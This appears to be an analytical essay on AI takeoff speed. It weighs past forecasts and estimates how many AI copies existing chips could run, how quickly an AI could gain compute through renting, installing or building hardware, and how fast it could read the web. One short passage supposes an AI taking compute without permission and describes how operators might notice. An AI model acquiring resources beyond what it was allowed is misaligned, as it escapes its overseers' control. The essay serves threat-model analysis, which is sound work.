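Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress can also hide very large increases when the earlier progress was fast. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, nor in image recognition with AlexNet, the 2012 program that persuaded many researchers to use neural networks. But computing capacity for AI has lately grown 2.6-fold in a year. Ten years at that pace is a 14,000-fold increase, so a thousandfold increase overnight would not count as a jump in this study.

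### What happened between 2020 and 2026

In 2021 Christiano correctly predicted that coding assistants would start out poor, improve gradually, and speed up programming well before the most powerful AI arrived. People also adopted AI widely while it was still worse than they were at most jobs. OpenAI counted 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, and Anthropic has since handed a growing share of its research to AI. AI has been giving some help with improving AI for years, so the idea that it would go from mediocre to good at this in only a month looks wrong.

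Yudkowsky committed himself to less, saying he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, stagnated for five years or if it took a massive leap in two. He did expect slow adoption and regulation to keep AI from having much visible effect on world output, and output has indeed kept growing at roughly 3% a year. Christiano thought output would very likely grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and that prediction has not yet been resolved.

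Christiano's numerical forecasts were often too cautious. He guessed that Codex would start at less than $10 million a year in value and double annually, which comes to at most $160 million by 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude Code, a later product of the same kind, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release.

Mathematics provides a more direct test. In early 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Models from two companies did so in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by two to one. But the result had an obvious precursor, since a Google DeepMind system had finished one point short of gold the year before. Christiano had also expected AI to move slowly through the human range on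 many tasks. In mathematics, only 16 months passed between the gold medals and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but AI is moving through the human range much more slowly in freelance work.

Hanson was right that advances would spread. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model trained to reason at length before answering, without disclosing its method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and its training method. Hanson was less right about content. Language models need vast amounts of it, but they learned law, chemistry and programming together through one training procedure, without anyone having to enter each subject separately. Yudkowsky counted the generality of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, as a refutation of Hanson. But he also thought this generality was shallow and built from memorised patterns, so by his own account it wasn't the general ability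 he expected to set off a takeoff.

There have been abrupt gains too. By the analysis discussed earlier, Claude Mythos made more than eight months of progress in two months. By AI Impacts' method, that is a jump of a little over six months, about a twentieth of the smallest jump the study counts. It looked dramatic because the trend was already so steep. The years since 2020 therefore fit Christiano's picture of many useful precursors better than they fit a leap from uselessness to great power. They are weak evidence against Yudkowsky's main claim, which is about an AI that can sustain its own improvement.

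### The same premises with different numbers

Suppose that AI's research ability doubles ten times during takeoff, roughly a thousandfold increase, and that the first doubling takes a year.

| Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|
| Half as long as the one before | 2 years |
| 10% less time than the one before | 6.5 years |
| The same time as the one before | 10 years |
| 20% more time than the one before | 26 years |

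In every row, a slightly worse AI comes before each better one, as Christiano says, and machines can design better machines throughout, as Good says. If the first doubling takes a week instead of a year, the two years in the top row become two weeks. We can't tell from the general arguments how long the first doubling takes or whether later ones get shorter. Both depend on how quickly improvements become harder to find and how much labour and computing power the AI can put into finding them, starting with how many copies can work on the first day.

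## Counting the AI workers that existing compute could run

The number of copies that could start work on the first day depends largely on the chips that already exist. According to AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, if there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AIs when the software arrives (a hardware overhang), many will probably be running almost at once, but if the software is still very expensive to run, powerful AIs will be rare for a time.

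A company that trains a large model today already has the chips it trained the model on, whereas Bostrom pictured a project buying its extra hardware.

### How training leaves room for copies

*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023) calculates how many tokens a model could produce on the chips used to train it. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as producing one, because calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much as making the prediction. Chips that trained a model on some number of tokens can therefore produce about three times as many in the same period.

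Suppose a company trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 90 days. The same chips could then produce 60 trillion tokens in 90 days, or 7.7 million a second, which is enough for about 190,000 copies writing 40 tokens a second each. This number doesn't depend directly on the model's size. A model ten times as large takes ten times as much compute to run, but training it on the same text in the same time also takes ten times as many chips. Developers usually train larger models on more text, though, so larger models tend to allow more copies. The calculation assumes that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training it, which is usually too optimistic.

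*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) instead estimates the number of copies from the hardware used for training. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 24,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip now usually used as the unit for counting AI hardware. One H100 can produce about 2,000 tokens a second by serving many requests together, so the cluster could run 1.2 million copies of the model at 40 tokens a second each.

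### Seven million workers at OpenAI

A number of copies doesn't show how much work they get done. Epoch AI tried to estimate that for OpenAI in October 2025, on the tasks that its model GPT-5 could already do:

1. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, judging by press reports, and used 44% of them, or 480,000, for inference.
2. At full speed an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, so 480,000 of them would perform 8 × 10²⁵ a day. Epoch AI assumes that they achieve 5% to 30% of their peak. At 12% they perform about 10²⁵ operations a day.
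3. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, GPT-5 could then produce roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
4. Usage figures give a similar answer. About 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, at 4,000 tokens each, come to 16 trillion tokens, and customers who connect their own software to the model add perhaps a quarter more. Combining both approaches, Epoch AI settles on a median of 19 trillion.

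Epoch AI then estimates in two ways how many tokens equal one person's working day. The first uses the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives 80 million workers. But a token of GPT-5's output may achieve less than a token of human thought, so the second uses METR's software tasks. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a full day's work, which gives between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

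Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million AI workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, a roughly 750-fold range. The median implies that each worker uses about 2.7 million tokens per working day, which is near the middle of the range from METR's tasks.

Seven million AI workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but only a small fraction of the world's workforce. The comparison with the leading AI companies matters more for takeoff. Epoch AI counts about 10,000 employees across those companies, many of them not researchers. If GPT-5 could have done all their work, there could have been 700 AI workers for each human employee.

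### Two other ways to divide

Chan and colleagues use the same method with rounder numbers. They estimate OpenAI's output at 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily output by this average gives 20 million researchers, and they allow for a factor of ten in either direction. The calculation counts each run as a full day of expert research, although the models of the time often fell short of that.

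An older method divides the available compute by the computing power of a human brain. Epoch AI uses a very uncertain figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain. That is 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so 10²⁵ operations a day would run about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and describes it as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million. That is a mistake, since 7 million is only about 60 times 116,000, or 70 times the rounded figure.

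The two estimates are also based on different working hours. Epoch AI's 7 million workers each work eight hours a day, while the 116,000 brains run 24 hours a day. Converted to eight-hour days, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, which reduces the gap to a factor of 20.

| Method | Available per day | Needed for one working day | AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 19 trillion tokens | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
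| METR's software tasks | 19 trillion tokens | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Epoch AI's combined estimate | 19 trillion tokens | about 2.7 million tokens (implied) | 7 million |
| Chan and colleagues | 10 trillion tokens | 500,000 tokens | 20 million |
| Brain's computing power, eight-hour day | 10²⁵ operations | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations | 350,000 |

The brain method gives the smallest number because it is a guess at the compute an AI would need to do everything a person does. Counting tokens measures the compute current models use on work they can already do.

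### Tokens per task

Much of the spread in the table comes from the number of tokens in a day's work, and the counting method alone can change the answer a hundredfold. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), teams of AI agents reworked finance papers, and a typical run produced 1.29 million tokens of output but used 126 million in total. Most of the total is rereading, because an agent goes back over its instructions and earlier work at every step. Rereading takes little new arithmetic because the chips store the results of the first reading in a *cache*, but they still have to hold those results in memory and fetch them again. Dividing a company's total token count by the output tokens per task could therefore greatly overstate the workforce.

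Longer projects use roughly as many tokens per day of human work as METR's tasks. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes an AI system that carried out studies with human participants, from the first idea to the finished manuscript. It used 32.5 million tokens and about 17 hours of running time per study, not counting data collection. Human-led studies of this kind can take weeks to months. The system used about 1.6 million tokens per day of human work if a person would have needed 20 working days for a study, or about 540,000 if they would have needed 60.

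Developers can also choose to use more compute per AI worker. *TasteVal* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.0 as an AI researcher looking for ways to train models with less compute, and its discoveries saved more compute when it used more tokens for reasoning. The most expensive setup cost 53% more than the next one down, and its results were 1.38 times as compute-efficient, although the 95% interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no gain. The same chips can therefore run fewer researchers if each one does more reasoning.

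### Keeping the chips busy

The estimated number of AI workers varies sixfold across Epoch AI's range for chip utilization, 5% to 30%. Utilization is low because a chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory before it can calculate with them. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) starts with a simple model in which the slower of these two steps sets the time per token. When H100s run a 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, each token of a single request takes about 21 milliseconds of one chip's time for fetching the parameters and 0.07 milliseconds for the arithmetic, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. With about 300 requests in a batch, the two steps take equally long, because one fetch serves the whole batch.

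Batching helps less when each request includes a long text, because the chip has to fetch a separate cache for every request. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the output of all the Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, that existed at the end of 2025 if they ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. They could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input.

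At 2.7 million tokens per worker per working day, the same chips running the same model could support 640 million AI workers with short inputs, or 16 million with long ones. Agents that write software average about 25,000 tokens of input per request, and long sessions run to several hundred thousand. If each AI had to keep a whole research project in its context, the number of workers would probably be nearer 16 million. Epoch AI estimates that the world's inference capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, so these numbers go out of date quickly.

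### If human level costs more to run

GPT-5 does not match people at everything, and the first AI that does may need much more compute to run. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers what happens if developers reach human level mainly by letting models reason for longer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies. Ord argues that if the model needs 100 times as much inference for each task, the same chips can start on only 1% as many tasks. That would reduce Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers to 70,000.

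The price of AI workers matters as well as their number. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 can do an hour of a software engineer's debugging for $1 to $10, while the engineer earns $50 to $100 an hour. If the AI needed 100 times as much inference, the same work would cost $100 to $1,000. A company would generally lose money by replacing the engineer, so it would have no profits from the switch to spend on renting more chips and running more copies.

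Chan and colleagues assume instead that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems, and their estimate of 20 million researchers depends on this assumption. Even if expert-level AI costs more at first, the extra cost may not last. They cite estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, partly through better hardware. At the slowest of these rates, a hundredfold extra cost would disappear in about two years, and the workforce would grow over that period instead of starting at full size.

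### A million copies or one very fast worker

A count of AI workers measures how much work they can do in a day, but not how soon they can finish any one job. A million copies can do a million separate jobs at once. A single worker a million times as fast could do those jobs in the same time, and could also do a million steps that each build on the last, but no company can turn its chips into such a worker.

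This is because, according to Erdil, chips running a model together must exchange results many times for every token, and the delays grow with the number of chips. Splitting the model across more chips shortens the time each one spends fetching parameters, but beyond a certain point the added delays make the model slower. For five well-known models on H100s, he estimates maximum speeds ranging from 106 tokens a second for GPT-4, on about 460 chips, to 215 for DeepSeek-V3, on 14 chips.

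A person thinking at 380 words a minute processes about 8 tokens a second, so these models seem 13 to 25 times as fast. But if a day's work takes 2.7 million tokens, a copy needs seven hours to do it at the lower speed and three and a half at the higher. Working around the clock, it does between three and seven days' work every 24 hours.

A million of the faster copies could finish a million unrelated programming jobs, that would each take a person a day, in a single morning. But a project made up of 1,000 such jobs, each dependent on the one before, would take them 145 days, because only one copy could usefully work at a time. A person would need about four years, so the gain is large but far less than millionfold.

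New hardware improves speed only gradually. Erdil finds that each new generation of Nvidia chips has been about 25% faster than the last at a given cost per token. Specialised chips can do better. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* mentions a Groq chip that ran a 70-billion-parameter model at 300 tokens a second.

Forecasters still often treat extra compute as extra people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that additional inference compute will be used to run more AI researchers, rather than to give each one more compute, and that research effort will grow in proportion to their number. The *extreme compute overhang* post argued that copies with identical parameters would cooperate unusually well, since a developer can give the same update to all of them. One reader replied that identical copies would share the same blind spots, and another doubted that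 a hundred thousand copies of GPT-4 could add up to a much smarter model. Some research also has to happen in sequence, however many copies are available.

### Would a project have any chips to spare?

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) rejects the idea of a hardware overhang. It argues that developers with a promising AI would already be running it on nearly as much hardware as they could get, because using less would "leave money on the table". A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* made much the same point in 2014, adding that cheap hardware can partly substitute for good software, so developers would have used it long before their AI reached human level.

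This is a good objection to Bostrom's picture of a small project that suddenly buys a lot of hardware. It is weaker against the overhang that training leaves behind, because a project that trains on every chip it can get will then have more chips for running copies. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a LessWrong discussion, suggests treating these as separate overhangs, one before human-level AI, when developers could still scale up training quickly, and one after it, when they could run many copies.

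*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also points to the chips that become free when training ends. By Epoch AI's figures, about 620,000 of OpenAI's H100-equivalents were for training and experiments. Moving all of them to inference would raise the 7 million workers to roughly 16 million, but would leave no chips for testing the workers' ideas or training a successor. The other 480,000 were serving customers, whom OpenAI would have had to turn away to use those chips for research.

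Those chips were also running earlier models. When a company finishes a new model, it replaces millions of existing AI workers with better ones, so the sudden gain is only the difference between the two models. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* argues that if the world can run so many copies of any model it can afford to train, AI as a whole will do more research than people do while each copy is still much less capable than a good researcher. On this view, weaker AIs use up most of the overhang before human-level AI arrives.

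The book's page answers that intelligence probably has thresholds. If no number of copies of the old model could do some crucial task, the first model that can do it will have millions of copies working on its first day. The page also imagines an AI that needs much of the world's compute discovering algorithms or chip designs that allow a thousand smarter AIs to run. As evidence that such efficiency gains are possible, it compares a data centre, which draws as much electricity as a small city, with a person, who needs about as much power as a large light bulb. The comparison suggests that AI could become far more efficient, but it doesn't show how long that would take.

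A commenter in the 2014 discussion also raised the possibility of a threshold, but recognized that it was a weak argument for fast takeoff. The overhang can make a sudden jump in ability much more important, but the jump itself still needs an explanation. A developer could test for a threshold by assigning the tasks that only the new model has completed to large teams of copies of the old model. If the teams succeed at a higher cost, the new model has made the work cheaper. If they fail no matter how many copies are added, the overhang for those tasks is real.

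## Estimating how fast an AI could obtain more compute

An AI that already runs on all its owner's free chips can get more compute in five ways. The quickest ways involve taking chips from someone else, and the ones that add to the world's supply take months or years. The table measures compute in H100-equivalents.

| Route | Lead time | How much it could add | Cost | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
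| Reassign the owner's chips | Hours to days | Up to about double, if the AI already has the research chips | Lost sales | Customers and contracts |
| Rent chips that others run | Days to months | Hundreds of thousands, perhaps a few million | Roughly $16,000 to $50,000 a year each | Other companies' long-term contracts |
| Install chips already made | Weeks to months | 4 to 8 million worldwide at the end of 2025 | The price of the chips and servers | Other buyers, and a shortage of powered buildings |
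| Build data centres | One to two years | About a million at the largest site | About $50,000 each, chips included | Power, permits and chip supply |
| Build chip factories | Several years | Faster growth in the whole world's supply | Tens of billions of dollars a factory | Memory, equipment and skilled staff |

### The world's stock of AI chips

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to install, or about 12 million if they take two. The unit compares chips by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a seventh-generation TPU, Google's AI chip, as about 2.3 H100s.

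The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. If the running stock has grown 2.6-fold since the end of 2025, it is now about 42 million H100-equivalents.

These figures understate how fast the number of AI workers can grow. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on memory and on the connections between chips, which a count of H100-equivalents doesn't measure.

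### Taking chips from customers or renting them

Switching chips from serving customers to running the AI mostly requires loading different software. The gain depends on how many chips the AI starts with. When OpenAI was using 44% of its chips to serve customers, an AI that already had all the others would have increased its compute 1.8 times by taking those chips. An AI that started with a tenth of the company's chips could have increased its compute tenfold by taking all the rest.

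The cost is the income those chips bring in. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, Anthropic earned $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $184 million a day. A company that expected its AI to leave every competitor behind might give up that income for a few months. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at about $132 billion at the end of September, enough to operate without that income for a while. But its customers would go to competitors, and Anthropic needs their money to pay for the compute it has on order.

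Far more chips belong to other companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of what was running worldwide. Most of the rest was also in use, including for choosing advertisements and social media posts. OpenAI reportedly rents mainly through long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A newcomer can't rent those chips until the contracts end, unless it pays the holder to give them up.

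Other evidence from 2026 also suggested that little compute was available to rent. The hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% by May. Epoch AI found that token use was growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the capacity to produce tokens.

Anthropic paid significantly higher prices for compute at short notice than it pays under its long-term agreements. It usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but in the third quarter its customers wanted more than it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before.

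Two other deals show roughly how much prices differ. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when it had on average perhaps a million H100-equivalents, so it paid about $16,000 for each. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its larger neighbour Colossus 2. That is less than $50,000 each, which would be the price if the deal covered only Colossus 1. At prices between $16,000 and $50,000, $5 billion rents between 100,000 and 310,000 H100-equivalents for a year. Anthropic probably had at least a million at the end of 2025, so even 310,000 more would have expanded its fleet by less than a third.

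A chip can sit idle for much of the day even when a customer is paying for it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes that about 20% of China's AI chips are working at any given moment, with a range of 10% to 30%. The idle chips include those in reserve, in transit and between jobs. These percentages come from conversations and other people's guesses, and they may not apply to American clouds.

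An AI might also take compute without permission. Operators of large clusters track the jobs on them and pay for the electricity, so the more compute the AI took, the sooner someone would probably notice. Using only idle chips would limit it to whatever was free each hour, while using busy ones would slow down other people's work, and they would look for the cause.

### Installing chips and building data centres

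The gap between chips sold and chips running was 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Installation can be quick. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported in May 2025 that its hardware started earning money about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 it had cut that to weeks. The supply of new chips is also large. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them, or 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

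Nearly all of these chips already have buyers, however. The AI's owner can speed up its own deliveries or pay another company for its place in the queue. Either way, the chips need a building with enough power and cooling, and few such buildings are empty.

The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), from the Hungarian business paper Világgazdaság, gives typical construction times of 12 to 18 months in China and 18 to 24 months in the United States. A company can build a single site faster. At Colossus 2, Epoch AI recorded no working chips in February 2025, about 280,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 and 560,000 in April 2026, and projected 1.1 million from July 2026.

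Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has grown much more slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reconstructs its history from satellite images. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, the first AI building started up in June 2025, and by August 2026 three buildings held about 81,000 H100-equivalents, around 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. A building there takes about two years to go from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation, including about three months to install the servers. Epoch AI expects the site to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

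Horinger is limited by chips rather than electricity. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing for the same power as Chinese ones, so a Chinese site with as much electricity as an American one gets about 40% of the compute. Huawei also can't get enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of it as China will supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. An AI in China could therefore put up data centers sooner than one in America but wait longer for the chips to fill them.

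Lower-performance chips also raise a site's cost per unit of compute. Horinger has cost about $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI puts the cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent.

In the United States, power is a more serious obstacle. Connecting a data centre to the grid can take longer than constructing the building, and the wait depends on the spare capacity of nearby lines and power stations. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. At New Carlisle's ratio of computing to power, 49 gigawatts would run about 31 million H100-equivalents.

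Developers avoid the wait in several ways. Some projects in Inner Mongolia connect their own power stations directly to the data centre. For one group of sites, Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack had several developers who already had land, permits and large power connections build in parallel. But the number of sites with power already connected is limited, and an AI trying to expand quickly would have to compete with other buyers for them.

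### Memory, packaging and new factories

One factory prints an AI chip's *logic die*, the part that calculates. Memory makers supply stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging plant joins the two closely enough for data to move quickly between them. A shortage at any of these steps limits the number of finished chips.

Epoch AI finds that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and the most advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Logic factories could therefore make about eight times as many dies for AI if they stopped making dies for phones and other products. But the 2025 supply of memory and packaging would be enough to finish only about a tenth more AI chips.

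The main bottleneck in AI chip production changes over time. Epoch AI identifies it as packaging in late 2024 and early 2025. It also finds that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. This suggests that memory has become scarcer than packaging, though designers also put more memory on each chip than before.

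Companies can sometimes expand packaging or memory production within existing plants, but building a new factory takes much longer. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021, and volume production started in late 2024. An AI that ordered a similar factory on its first day would wait more than three years for volume production, unless it found a much faster way to build one.

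### How money turns into compute

Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of this is due within a year. At the $16,000 a year that OpenAI paid per H100-equivalent in 2025, $70 billion would rent about 4.4 million H100-equivalents for a year, and $895 billion would rent about 11 million for five years. Falling prices should increase both numbers.

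A company can sign such contracts quickly, but the hardware arrives more gradually. Anthropic's purchase commitments, one part of the total, rose from $55 billion to about $314 billion in under a year.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how one of these purchases was financed. Anthropic agreed to lease more than a gigawatt's worth of TPUs for five years. Investors promised $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy those TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, whose payments go towards the debt. The investors release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. The interest rate on the largest part of that $30 billion is 5.75% a year. The rate is 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which Broadcom doesn't cover and investors get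 back last.

Separate project companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build five data centres for Anthropic, and Google promised to cover part of the losses if rent payments stop. Anthropic had announced the programme when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers' compute.

The Information instead describes capital as the main bottleneck, and cites an estimate by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. Both views may be right about different stages. One company can still borrow against its future income and take a larger share of the world's chips. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their share grows by a third each year, reaching 40% after two and a half years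 and about 80% after five.

After that, they can only grow as fast as the whole industry. The world already spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, almost 1% of its output. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth in compute would then require spending to more than double every year, which it thinks is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

Competitors could also refuse to sell compute, however much money the buyer has. Anthropic's commitments include about $121 billion to Google and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI business, and both develop rival models. They rent chips to Anthropic because it pays well, but they might prefer to keep those chips if they thought Anthropic's AI was about to become much more capable than theirs.

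### When AI helps design and make chips

The AI could also improve chip designs. Google has used AlphaChip, an AI from DeepMind, to lay out parts of several generations of its TPU chips. Better designs don't need new factories, so they take effect sooner than expanding production does. But they can't improve chips already in use, and a finished design needs months of manufacturing and testing before it ships in large numbers.

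AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which is older and covers the years to 2027, projected that the world's AI compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year, with chips becoming 1.35 times as good and production growing 1.65-fold. If AI doubled the speed at which chips improve, they would become 1.82 times as good each year. Compute would then grow threefold a year, and a tenfold increase would take 2.1 years instead of 2.9. Even this is optimistic, because part of the improvement in chips comes from finer manufacturing processes, which engineers have to develop by making and testing real wafers.

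In the slowest feedback loop, AI and robots build more factories, power stations and robots, which are then used to build still more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to do research would probably lead to explosive industrial growth as well as faster technological progress. It also predicts that progress would speed up less in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, which would include much of chipmaking.

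The speed of this loop depends on how long industry takes to build a copy of itself. If everything needed to make chips could double in two years, output would grow 41% a year. The supply of AI chips is already growing faster than that, at 2.5-fold a year, and industry would have to double every nine months to match it. Supply can grow this fast because AI companies are drawing factories, memory, power and money away from the rest of the economy. Once they have taken most of what is available, further growth has to come from new production, and robots would have to speed up construction a great deal just to keep the present pace. This loop could transform a takeoff that lasts ten years, but it would have little effect on one that lasts six months.

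### Three years with short and long lead times

Suppose an AI starts with 2 million H100-equivalents at a company that has 4 million, in a world that has 40 million and added 25 million in the past year.

If lead times are short, the company gives the AI all its chips within two days, which raises the AI's share of the world's compute from 5% to 10%. Renting chips and buying other companies' places in the queue raises that share to 20% after three months. Suppliers of memory, packaging, buildings and power all expand within a year of receiving an order, so the amount of compute added each year keeps growing 2.5-fold.

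If lead times are long, contracts delay the first step by a month and the second until the end of the year. New factories and power connections take more than three years. The compute added each year grows by only 30%, and that growth comes from the same factories making better chips.

The AI keeps 20% of the world's compute from then on in both cases. The table gives the results in millions of H100-equivalents.

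| Time | World, short lead times | The AI, short lead times | World, long lead times | The AI, long lead times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 2 | 40 | 2 |
| 1 week | 41 | 4 | 41 | 2 |
| 3 months | 56 | 11 | 48 | 5 |
| 1 year | 103 | 21 | 73 | 15 |
| 2 years | 259 | 52 | 115 | 23 |
| 3 years | 649 | 130 | 170 | 34 |

The AI has ten times its original compute after about a year with short lead times and after 20 months with long ones. The difference between the two cases comes mostly from how quickly the AI can obtain other people's chips in the first three months, and entirely from how quickly suppliers expand after the first year. If nobody will rent or sell to the company, the AI's share stays at 10%, which halves every figure for the AI from the first year on.

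The faster case also requires a great deal of money. In its third year, the world adds almost 16 times as much compute as in the year before the example began. Even if a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, annual spending has to rise about sevenfold, from $1 trillion to $7 trillion. Without an economic boom, the need for this much money could by itself bring the result closer to the slower case.

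Even with short lead times, the AI's compute doubles more slowly over time. The first doubling takes two days and the second about three months, but by the second year each doubling takes about nine months. More chips can therefore give an AI a sudden early boost, but for its growth to keep accelerating over the following months, most further gains would have to come from better software.

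## Estimating how fast an AI could take in what is written

An AI could also improve without new chips, by learning more of what people have already written. Bostrom thought this content overhang might make a human-level AI easy to improve. *Superintelligence 6* summarises his argument that a machine becomes as intelligent as a person before it has read very much. Because it reads far faster than a person, once it has access to the internet it soon knows more than anyone and becomes much more capable.

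In the 2014 discussion of that chapter, a commenter asked why such a machine would still have all that reading to do, since its developers would already have improved earlier, less intelligent machines by teaching them to read and giving them most of the internet. Someone replied that machines below human level might not be able to read at all, but conceded that such a sudden jump in ability would need explaining.

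Language models did most of their reading before they learned to reason well, which is the order the objection implies and the opposite of what Bostrom imagined. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the best models of early 2023 had more general knowledge than any living person, but did little better than random guessing on science questions that need a lot of reasoning. Two years later, the best models outscored doctoral-level experts on those questions.

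The objection assumes that an AI has learned whatever it has read, which is often false for language models. A model can miss most of the facts in a text from its training data, so some content overhang can remain in texts that an AI has already read.

### How long the reading would take

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated how much text people have put online, and they later updated their figures to 2024. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that most public training sets draw on, holds about 130 trillion tokens. The *indexed web*, meaning the pages that search engines list, holds about 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Adding social media, private messages and other text that search engines can't reach gives about 3,100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues think only 10% to 40% of web text, after duplicates are removed,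 is worth training on.

To approximate one developer's reading speed, we can use Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's models produced 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. By May 2026, Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, or about 104 trillion a day. In the last column of the table, we divide by the 3.5 billion tokens a person could read in a lifetime.

| Text | Tokens | At OpenAI's 2025 rate | At Google's 2026 rate | Human lifetimes of reading |
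|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 7 days | 30 hours | 37,000 |
| Useful part of the indexed web | 51 to 204 trillion | 3 to 11 days | 12 to 47 hours | 15,000 to 58,000 |
| All of the indexed web | 510 trillion | 27 days | 5 days | 146,000 |
| Whole web, including private text | 3,100 trillion | 163 days | 30 days | 886,000 |

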